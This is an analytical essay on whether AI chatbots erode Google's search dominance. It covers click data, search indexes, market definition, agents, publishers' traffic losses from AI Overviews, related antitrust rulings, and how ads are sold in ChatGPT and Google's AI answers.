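Google learns from clicks which pages satisfy people. A chatbot collects richer signals, such as a user replying "no, the one in Ohio" or asking the same question in different words. These replies can show that an answer failed, but seldom which web page would have been better.

Shi and colleagues found that only 5.4 percent of ChatGPT sessions led to a recorded visit to an outside website, compared with 31.1 percent of Google searches. Over ten months, households in the sample made about 168,000 such visits from ChatGPT and 31.5 million from Google, 187 times as many. A developer that wants to train a ranking system on clicks would therefore learn very little from ChatGPT's many users. Google may also collect fewer clicks as more people read its summaries instead of opening a page, but it already has a huge store of past clicks.

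There is little public evidence on how much a chatbot improves when it is trained on more user conversations. A test could follow the design that Klein and colleagues used with the search engine Cliqz, keeping the model the same and varying only the amount of user data it is trained on. Until someone does this, the best evidence is that new companies such as xAI and DeepSeek produced leading models within months, before they had many users. That suggests a lack of conversations is not yet a barrier comparable to the lack of Google's click data. Click data remains a barrier for the part of a chatbot that searches the web.

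### Who has an index, and what it costs to do without one

In 2025 only Google and Microsoft had full web indexes that they used to ground popular chatbots. OpenAI is trying to join them. *ChatGPT is building its own search index while your clicks disappear* (2026), from the marketing newsletter Stacked Marketer, reports that an OpenAI test named "prefer-index-over-serp-v3" compared the company's own index with results from outside search engines. The newsletter cites research by the company Peec AI, which also found signs of separate indexes for news, shopping, academic papers and other material.

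OpenAI's search had not become independent by November. 凤凰网's *OpenAI称ChatGPT搜索查询量已达谷歌20%* (2026), citing The Verge, reported that it probably still relied heavily on Bing and that there was speculation it sent some queries to Google. If either is true, ChatGPT has taken users from search engines while remaining a customer of at least one of them.

The price OpenAI pays for search results is not public, but at an assumed one cent per search, 2.7 billion searches a day would cost about $10 billion a year. An expense of that size would explain why OpenAI wants its own index. OpenAI is large enough that it could negotiate a lower price, and it could spread the large fixed cost of an index over many queries. A small chatbot company can do neither, so it has to buy results from a search company that may also offer a competing chatbot, or apply for the data and results that Google must now supply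 to approved rivals.

### Paying for free answers

OpenAI's advertising business reached an annual rate of more than $1 billion within 200 days, Fry said. Google's parent company, Alphabet, took in $63.35 billion from search and related services in the third quarter of 2026. If ChatGPT really handles 2.7 billion search-like queries a day, its ads earn about $1 per thousand queries. Google's revenue is roughly $50 per thousand searches, based on its January 2025 figure of 5 trillion searches a year. Google's true figure is lower because the number of searches has grown since then, but the gap would still be very large.

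OpenAI earns more from subscriptions than from advertising, and investors have been willing to fund its growth. A company can use that money to provide free answers for years, but it would struggle to win a browser's default placement by sharing ad revenue. If Google shares $14 or $15 per thousand searches with a browser developer, a chatbot company earning $1 per thousand would need other income to match that payment. An app that people open by choice is therefore more valuable to OpenAI.

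Google has to pay for AI answers too. Pichai said in July 2026 that the cost of an AI Mode response had fallen to its lowest level since launch, but an AI Mode query still brought in less money than an ordinary search. Alphabet invested $51.4 billion in the third quarter, largely in computing, and its free cash flow was negative $9.1 billion. That spending also supports cloud customers and many other products, so it can't all be counted as a cost of defending search. But it does mean Google can no longer use current income to pay for everything it builds, as it could when it was signing the default contracts.

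### Whether search engines and chatbots are one market

Because search is free, the hypothetical monopolist test has to use a drop in quality instead of a price increase. Suppose one company owned every general search engine in the United States and lowered their quality by showing more ads, raising its revenue per search by 5 percent. As with Google's ad price experiments, the change would be profitable unless the company lost more than 4.8 percent of its searches. If so many people would switch to chatbots that the change became unprofitable, chatbots belong in the same market as search engines.

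The 39 percent drop among new ChatGPT users is not directly comparable to the 4.8 percent figure. Shi and colleagues measured how searches changed when a household started using a chatbot, whereas the test concerns what would happen if search got worse. People who have already moved their easiest questions to ChatGPT may have kept Google for finding websites and videos, and a few more ads on Google would not make a chatbot better at that. Chatbots could therefore take many of Google's searches while leaving it less likely to lose the rest.

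The searches that move to chatbots also differ in their value to Google. If one search in five brought in all of a search engine's ad revenue, chatbots could take a quarter of the other searches without reducing that revenue at first. In early 2025, people seldom used chatbots for shopping. Google's ad prices suggest that advertisers have not found an easy substitute since then. In the third quarter of 2026, the number of clicks rose by 8 percent even though the price of a click rose by 4 percent, according to *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026). Higher demand or better ads could explain some of the price increase.

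The result may also depend on which product the test starts with. Suppose one company owned every chatbot and limited how much people could use the free versions. Someone looking for information could go to Google, but someone who wanted a program or a cover letter written would find ordinary search results a poor replacement. AI Mode makes the boundary between chatbots and search harder to draw, because it answers questions much as ChatGPT does but is part of a search engine. A court could decide that AI Mode and ChatGPT compete to answer questions while ordinary search remains a separate market.

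Shi and colleagues note that since August 2026 the European Commission has treated ChatGPT as one of the largest search engines under the Digital Services Act, which imposes duties on services with many users. The designation depends on what ChatGPT does and how many people use it, so it doesn't settle whether people would switch to ChatGPT if Google's results got worse.

Counting chatbots and search engines as one market might not help Google much, because it could still have a dominant share. If Google still has about 89 percent of ordinary search, and ChatGPT has a fifth of Google's volume, as OpenAI estimates, Google's share of the combined market would be about 76 percent. With seoClarity's estimate, it would be about 84 percent. Adding other chatbots would lower these figures, and adding Gemini to Google's side would raise them. The calculation is only suggestive, because it mixes American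 and worldwide numbers.

Google probably has the best data on this question, because it already tracks how much its Gemini app draws queries away from its search engine. An outside researcher could randomly assign some people to see more ads or worse results, then compare whether they and a control group open a chatbot on any of their devices. The test would have to run for months, because habits change slowly, and measure lost ad revenue as well as lost searches. Long outages would offer weaker evidence, because someone who uses ChatGPT for an afternoon while Google is down may return to Google afterward.

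### Erosion, extension or a new dominant firm

The strongest sign that Google's power is eroding is that it has accepted less money per query. Google's 2020 study of lower search quality had suggested that it had little to fear from rivals, but in 2026 it promoted AI Mode even though its business chief, Philipp Schindler, acknowledged that its answers earned less. A company without serious competition would have had less reason to hurry. Search revenue growth slowed from 19 percent in the first quarter of 2026 to 17 percent in the second and 12 percent in the third, and Google gave lower AI Mode revenue as one reason (Southern, 2026, *Google Says Lower AI Mode Monetization Weighed On Search Growth*). But Google has not lost its customers, since its search business is still growing by 12 percent a year despite its size.

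So far, the evidence suggests that Google is extending its position in search to AI answers. It has its own index, years of click data, leading models and a search page that billions of people already use. Within about a year, its AI Mode reached a size that few independent chatbots have matched. Apple has also agreed to use Google's Gemini models, though Google will not get Apple users' data. Google could still lose its position if people came to prefer another company's answers, and AI Mode's lower revenue leaves it with less to spend on keeping users.

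OpenAI is the obvious candidate to gain similar power. Many people now go to ChatGPT first, and OpenAI did not need exclusive contracts to attract them. But no clear barrier protects ChatGPT's share, which has already slipped as Gemini has grown. A chatbot that remembers years of a person's conversations could become harder to leave than a search engine, giving OpenAI a barrier that Google never had, though this is still mostly a prediction.

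Google could lose some information searches to OpenAI while keeping nearly all the shopping searches that pay for its business, and it could also supply search results to a large part of the AI industry.

### When software does the searching

Agents could affect Google's hold on search differently from chatbots that only answer questions, because agents act on what they find. Nick Turley of OpenAI gave the court an example in which a person asks an assistant to buy shoes, and it finds several pairs and completes the purchase. OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse are personal agents of this kind, and Google has released its own, Gemini Spark.

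People stay with Google partly because they have never given Bing a fair trial, but the developer of an AI agent can test several search engines on thousands of tasks and have the agent send each query to the one with the best results for the price. The agent could use a cheap index for common questions and pay for Google's only when it needs a rare page. If agents became a common way to search, competition would depend less on Google's brand and its place in Safari and more on the quality and price of its index. Only a few companies could supply such an index, so Google might keep much of its power as a wholesaler.

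An agent may not need a web index for shopping. Google executive Sissie Hsiao testified that a chatbot needs either an index or retailers' own databases to know which products are for sale and at what price. If large retailers supply that information directly, an agent can compare shoes without running a web search, and Google loses one of its most valuable kinds of query. Small shops that cannot connect to every agent would still need an index to help customers find them.

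Whoever runs the agent would then choose for the user. A search engine lists several shops for the user to choose from, whereas an agent may buy from one without showing the others. Switching agents could also be harder than changing a default search engine, because a shopping agent needs the user's payment details and a record of their preferences. Many people will first use an agent on a phone controlled by Google, Apple or Samsung. The search judgment limits the contracts Google can use to have its agent put first on other companies' devices, but it does not stop Google from putting its own agent first in Chrome or on its own phones.

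## Advertising and publishers when answers replace links

When Google answers a question with an AI summary, the user may never visit a publisher's website, and without that visit DFP and AdX have no ad space to sell. Publishers are losing visits just as they stand to gain a larger share of what advertisers pay under the ad tech ruling. Google also loses its fees on the display ads the user would have seen, but it keeps the revenue from ads next to its own answers. OpenAI has meanwhile built an ad business in which it writes the answers, owns the ad space and runs the auction itself.

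### How many clicks the summaries cost

Pew Research Center (2025) analyzed the browsing of 900 American adults who had agreed to share it. The participants made 68,879 Google searches in March 2025, according to PPC Land's *AI search summaries reduce link clicks for Google users*, and 18 percent of those produced an AI summary. People clicked on an ordinary result in 8 percent of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 15 percent of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source cited in the summary in only about 1 percent of visits to pages with a summary.

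These figures don't prove that the summaries caused the difference. Google shows summaries mostly for questions, and someone who asks how many ounces are in a pound may not click on anything even without one. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) used regression analysis on a month of browsing by 900 adults. It also found that when a summary appeared, people clicked less and more of them ended their browsing there. But regression can adjust only for measured differences between searches.

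*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) describes an experiment that avoids this problem, in which Agarwal and Sen studied 1,000 users for two weeks in 2026. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) reports that AI Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38 percent and increased searches without any click by 33 percent. If each search leads to at most one click, these percentages imply that the summaries raised the share of searches ending without a click from about 54 percent to about 71 percent. The summaries did not make users more satisfied with the results, which weakens the argument that a better product justifies publishers' losses. Two weeks may be too short for people to learn when they can rely on a summary.

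*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* tracked hundreds of thousands of Wikipedia articles through the introduction of AI Overviews and found that the articles lost search traffic. Many searches showed no summary, so the loss was probably larger than average for those that did. The paper contrasts this with a study by Zhang and colleagues, in which the summaries increased engagement on Reddit. A summary can replace an encyclopedia entry more easily than it can replace a discussion among owners of the same car.

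For commercial publishers the evidence is weaker, because it comes mostly from their own reports. In a survey by the trade group Digital Content Next, the median publisher's visits from Google search fell 10 percent from a year earlier over eight weeks in mid-2025. *The Government Should Bring the Next Case Against Google for AI* (Singh, 2026) cites estimates of declines of about 25 percent, and about 50 percent for certain publishers or kinds of search. A few sites lost far more. The travel blog The Planet D closed after its traffic fell 90 percent, and the music site Stereogum blamed AI Overviews for the loss of 70 percent of its ad revenue. Changes in Google's ranking or in readers' habits could have contributed to these losses.

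Thubron writes in *Google's AI Overviews cut link clicks by almost 50%* that Google has long disputed that AI Overviews take clicks from websites. The company called Pew's method flawed and its sample of searches unrepresentative. In August 2025 Google's head of search, Liz Reid, wrote that total clicks from Google to websites were about the same as a year earlier, but Google did not publish the underlying data.

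Google's statement about total clicks could be true even if the experiment is right. Suppose summaries appear on 18 percent of searches and cut clicks on those searches by 38 percent. If those searches would otherwise have led to as many clicks on average as other searches, total clicks would fall by about 7 percent, and a rise of about 7 percent in searches would make up for it. Total clicks could also stay stable while readers move from newspapers to Reddit or video, leaving many publishers with far fewer readers.

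### What a lost visit is worth to each side

Google can afford this loss more easily than publishers can, as an example with 1,000 searches shows. The example assumes that summaries cause the whole difference in Pew's click rates. Each website visit produces four display ad impressions, which AdWords advertisers buy through AdX at $10 per thousand, with the same fees as in the earlier examples.

| Per 1,000 searches | Without summaries | With summaries |
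|---|---|---|
| Visits to websites | 150 | 80 |
| Display impressions | 600 | 320 |
| Publishers receive | $4.08 | $2.18 |
| Google's ad tech fees | $1.92 | $1.02 |

Publishers lose $1.90 and Google loses 90 cents in fees. But Google earns roughly $50 per thousand searches from search ads, so raising that revenue by less than 2 percent would cover its loss. Publishers have no similar revenue to offset their loss unless Google pays them for the answers.

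The loss of visits could also cancel what publishers gain from the ad tech ruling. A publisher would earn 12.5 percent more per impression by selling to AdWords advertisers through an exchange that charges half of AdX's fee, but losing 11 percent of its impressions would leave it no better off. Judge Brinkema listed AI among the possible threats to open-web display ads, and none of her remedies can restore lost visits.

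### Why publishers can't simply refuse

A publisher can block OpenAI's crawler and still appear in Google. Blocking Google's crawler removes the publisher from Google's search results, which many websites depend on for readers. Google offers a separate control called Google-Extended, but in 2025 it covered only some uses of a publisher's pages, as Judge Mehta explained in his remedies opinion for the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia:

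| Google's use of the page | Could a publisher refuse and stay in search? |
|---|---|
| Training its general AI models | Yes |
| Grounding answers in the Gemini app and Vertex AI | Yes |
| Adjusting the AI models used in search | No |
| Showing content in AI Overviews | No |

Google-Extended lets publishers in the search index refuse some AI training, so Singh goes too far in writing that they must let Google train AI on their pages. But the control did not cover the use that competes most directly with their websites.

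The enforcers asked Judge Mehta to make Google let publishers choose, for each product, whether it could use their content. This would have let a newspaper stay in the search index while keeping its articles out of AI Overviews. The enforcers also asked him to ban contracts that give Google exclusive access to a publisher's content or require the publisher to offer Google terms at least as good as any rival's.

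The judge refused both requests. He had seen no exclusive content contract between Google and a publisher. Lorin Hitt, an economist who testified for Google, said that "everybody's working with everybody else," and the enforcers did not rebut him. On the right to refuse, the judge accepted that publishers were "caught between a rock and a hard place" but noted that none had testified. He also said the request fell outside the case, because Google had broken the law through contracts with companies that distribute its search engine, not through its treatment of websites. Digiday quoted an anonymous media executive who called the decision a "cop out."

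The enforcers could have avoided the lack of testimony. The judge's point about the scope of the case is harder to overcome, but the request had more to do with competition in AI than his reasoning suggests. Some AI companies pay publishers for content, while Google can use the same pages in AI Overviews without payment because publishers need its search traffic. If those payments are large, Google's position in search gives it a cost advantage in AI answers. The judge had extended other remedies to chatbots to keep Google from carrying its position in search into AI, so better evidence about content costs might have tied this request more closely to the violation.

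A right to refuse would probably not bring many readers back if only a few publishers used it. If ten newspapers report the same election result and one withdraws from AI Overviews, Google can write the summary from the other nine, and the newspaper that withdrew still loses clicks. The right would be worth more to a publisher with information no one else has, such as a site that tests washing machines. It could also help publishers negotiate payment, especially as a group, though competitors that agree on terms can face antitrust claims.

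### Penske Media's failed lawsuit

Penske Media, which owns *Rolling Stone* and *Variety*, sued Google in September 2025 over its use of articles in AI answers. Its February 2026 brief described a bargain in which publishers let Google copy their pages and received readers in return. According to PPC Land's *Penske Media says Google's forced choice broke longstanding web bargain*, the company claimed that Google forced publishers into an illegal exchange, tied separate products together and protected its search monopoly.

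Judge Mehta dismissed Penske Media's case against Google on 30 September 2026, along with a similar suit by Chegg, an education company. The claim about a forced exchange, known as reciprocal dealing, requires an agreement in which each side buys from the other. Publishers had only an expectation of traffic, and "an expectation is not an agreement," the judge wrote, as quoted in *Penske Media Lawsuit Against Google for AI Search Summaries of Articles Dismissed* (Bryant, 2026).

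The tying claims failed for related reasons. Google doesn't promise publishers any particular amount of traffic, so the judge did not see traffic as something Google sold on the condition that publishers supply content for AI. He also saw AI Overviews as part of search, not a separate product. He had reached a similar conclusion on 20 March, when he dismissed a suit by two newspaper publishers, Helena World Chronicle and Emmerich Newspapers. In that case, he also found that neither publisher took part in the market for general search services, according to Mealey's *Judge Dismisses Publishers’ AI Antitrust Tying Claims Against Google* (2026).

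The tie between DFP and AdX was much easier to prove than a tie between AI Overviews and Google search would be, because publishers could buy an ad server separately, while no one sells AI Overviews without the search engine. ChatGPT's popularity doesn't establish separate demand for a summary inside Google search, though publishers could argue it shows that people want answers separately from a page of links.

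Singh argues that the rulings reject the publishers' theories but leave open one based on monopsony power, a dominant buyer's power to pay less than it would have to in a competitive market. On this theory, Google obtains each page both to list it in search and to supply AI products. Publishers depend on Google's search traffic, so Google can demand the second use without paying for it.

This theory concerns what Google buys, so it doesn't depend on whether search and AI Overviews are one product for users. Other AI companies' licenses suggest that publishers can sell the use of their content in AI separately. But some of those companies may have paid mainly to avoid copyright suits, which would make their payments a poor guide to a competitive price. A plaintiff would also have to show harm to competition, and publishers' lower income might not be enough. Singh thinks the government is better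 equipped than a publisher to bring such a novel case.

Judge Mehta said the court was not "unsympathetic" to publishers but suggested that Congress or regulators were better placed to help (Rao, *Are AI Overviews killing websites?*, 2026). Publishers can also try to negotiate licenses. Google has started a pilot that pays roughly 100 publishers for contributing to AI Overviews, AI Mode and Gemini (PYMNTS, *US Judge Dismisses Publisher Antitrust Cases Against Google Over AI Search*, 2026). The pilot shows that Google can pay publishers for the use of their work in AI, but Google chooses whom to pay, and most websites are not included.

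### European and British measures

European regulators have gone further than the American courts. In December 2025 the European Commission opened an antitrust investigation into whether Google was using publishers' content for AI answers without paying them fairly or giving them a real chance to refuse. In October 2025 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) gave Google a special status that lets the regulator set rules for the company's search services without first proving a violation. In January 2026 the CMA proposed that Google let publishers keep their content out of AI Overviews without leaving ordinary search.

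The British proposal closely resembles the remedy that Judge Mehta rejected, but the CMA did not have to tie it to Google's contracts with Apple or Samsung. A rule in one country may still leave publishers unprotected elsewhere, unless Google finds it easier to give publishers the same control everywhere.

### How OpenAI sells ads in ChatGPT

OpenAI began selling ads in February 2026 to help pay for the free version of ChatGPT. By October it had more than 100,000 advertisers, up from 20,000 in late August, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. It chooses ads separately from writing the answer, so a delay in one does not hold up the other. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes how the system finds possible ads, and OpenAI's help pages explain the auction:

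1. The ad system turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent its meaning, and looks for ads that match.
2. A language model interprets the conversation and nominates ads.
3. An auction chooses among the eligible ads by relevance and bid.
4. The advertiser pays for each thousand views or for each valid click, depending on the type of campaign.

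OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* describes its ad sales as a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction," the same general type Google uses for search ads. Advertisers set the most they will pay. PPC Land's *OpenAI opens ChatGPT Ads Manager to all US businesses with CPC bidding* reports that the default maximum is $60 per thousand views and that OpenAI suggests starting at $3 to $5 per click. Even an advertiser that asks OpenAI to find likely buyers may pay per click, whether or not anyone buys.

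Advertisers were paying between $3 and $22 a click for ChatGPT ads in September, and OpenAI had published no benchmarks to explain the range, according to *6 Months Into ChatGPT Ads* (Osmundson, 2026). In *ChatGPT ad visits earn shops $0.89 against $2.45 for Google search ads*, Rijo (2026) compared what shops earned from each visit. To match the return on Google ads, an advertiser could pay only about 26 cents for a click from ChatGPT, but one paid $1.72.

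Those figures imply that a Google click cost the shops about 72 cents. A shop that paid $1.72 for 89 cents in sales would lose money even before the cost of the goods. It might accept the loss if new customers came back later, or if it was testing the service with a small budget. The $1.72 comes from a single account, so it is weak evidence of what most advertisers pay.

ChatGPT's advertising business is still small. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports an annual rate of $1 billion, about 0.4 percent of what Google's search business earns at its latest quarterly rate. If all of the $1 billion came from clicks at $3 each, ChatGPT users would be clicking on about 900,000 ads a day, or one for every 3,000 of the 2.7 billion daily search-like queries that OpenAI's later estimate implies.

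OpenAI is trying to make the ads more useful to both users and advertisers. In October, it introduced a visual format and more tools for measuring results. It is also testing Sponsored Agents, which let a person who clicks on an ad talk to the advertiser's own chatbot, according to OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI*. If people can get what they need from that conversation, they may click on an ad without visiting the advertiser's website.

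### Ads in Google's answers and other chatbots

Google sells ads in AI Overviews through its existing search ad system, usually by the click. When it expanded these ads in 2025, advertisers could not buy the spaces separately or see how ads there performed on their own. Only ads from campaigns that allowed broad matching or automated targeting could appear inside a summary. This rule was practical because few advertisers can predict the exact wording of a long question, but it also gave advertisers another reason to give up control over their keywords.

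AI Mode earns less per query than ordinary search, but Google does not report revenue from ads in AI answers separately, so outsiders can't tell whether the cause is lower ad prices, fewer clicks or fewer ads.

AI companies have taken different approaches to advertising. Microsoft sells ads in Copilot through the advertising platform it uses for Bing. Since December 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with its assistant to choose ads on Facebook and Instagram, so it can earn ad revenue from the assistant without showing ads in it. Perplexity started selling sponsored follow-up questions in 2024 but was phasing out ads by early 2026. Anthropic promised in February 2026 to keep Claude free of ads.

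### Hidden prices could return

Any company that scores ads for quality can change what advertisers pay even if their bids stay the same, as Google did with its pricing knobs. OpenAI has not published its formula, but the simplest version works like Google's, multiplying each bid by a relevance score. Suppose one advertiser bids $4 a click with a score of 9, and another bids $5 with a score of 6. The first wins by 36 points to 30 and pays $3.33, just enough to stay ahead. If OpenAI raises the second ad's score to 7, the first advertiser still wins but pays $3.89.

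The second ad may really have become more relevant, but the winning advertiser cannot check. Advertisers also have less control over where their ads appear than Google once gave them. They can describe suitable conversations or list keywords, but OpenAI says these "context hints" are not exact-match keywords.

Automated bidding makes prices even harder to judge. OpenAI's *Maximize results bid strategy* is the default for eligible new groups of ads, and it does not guarantee a cost per click or sale. Suppose it spends an advertiser's $100 budget on 25 clicks at $4 each. The advertiser can see the average price, but not whether different bids could have bought 33 clicks at $3. OpenAI sets the bids and receives the money, though advertisers can set a maximum bid themselves.

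None of this makes OpenAI a monopolist. Google's experiments were evidence of monopoly power because they showed that it could raise prices without losing its advertisers. Advertisers disappointed by ChatGPT can go back to Google, and the poor returns Rijo describes give many of them a reason to. Hidden price increases would be stronger evidence of that power if advertisers kept paying them after ChatGPT's results stopped improving.

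In Google's case, the disclosure rule in the search judgment gives advertisers some protection. It should cover price changes for ads in AI answers if Google sells those ads through the text ad auction. But if Google moves more of its advertising into new formats that don't count as text ads, the rule wouldn't require it to report price increases there.

### Where the comparison with ad tech fails

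Last Look harmed publishers that were paying Google to get them the best price. In ChatGPT, OpenAI sells only its own ad space, so it has no publisher clients to harm or outside exchange to exclude. It can choose to sell to its own advertisers first. Facebook sells ads in much the same way.

The draft ad tech judgment offers little help as advertising moves into chatbots. It covers open-web display ads, so Google would not have to let AdX's rivals sell space in AI Mode, and OpenAI was never a party to the case. An advertiser's main protection is being able to spend its money elsewhere.

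ChatGPT's ad system is becoming slightly less closed. OpenAI has made deals with PubMatic and Magnite to fill unused ad space, according to The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space*. Advertisers can set budgets and place bids through those companies' software, but OpenAI's system still controls the ads. If outside bids begin to compete with bids from OpenAI's own tools for the same space, OpenAI could see the outside bids before deciding which ad to show.

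That could disadvantage the outside companies, but OpenAI would have less reason than Google did to reject their best offers. Suppose an advertiser using an outside company offers $25 per thousand views and one using OpenAI's tool offers $20. If the outside company takes 10 percent, OpenAI receives $22.50 from the first offer, which is still more than the second. Google could gain by sending a publisher the lower offer because Google earned its fee from AdX, while the publisher bore the loss.

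The conflict could return if a chatbot company began selling ads in other companies' products, and the search judgment may put Google in that position. A rival chatbot company that becomes a Qualified Competitor can show Google's ads in its answers and mix them with its own. Google would then supply ads to a company that competes with it for users. If Google could see the best competing price for the rival's ad space before making its own offer, it would have the advantage that Last Look gave AdX. The rival could protect itself by running the final auction and keeping other bids secret until Google had submitted its own.
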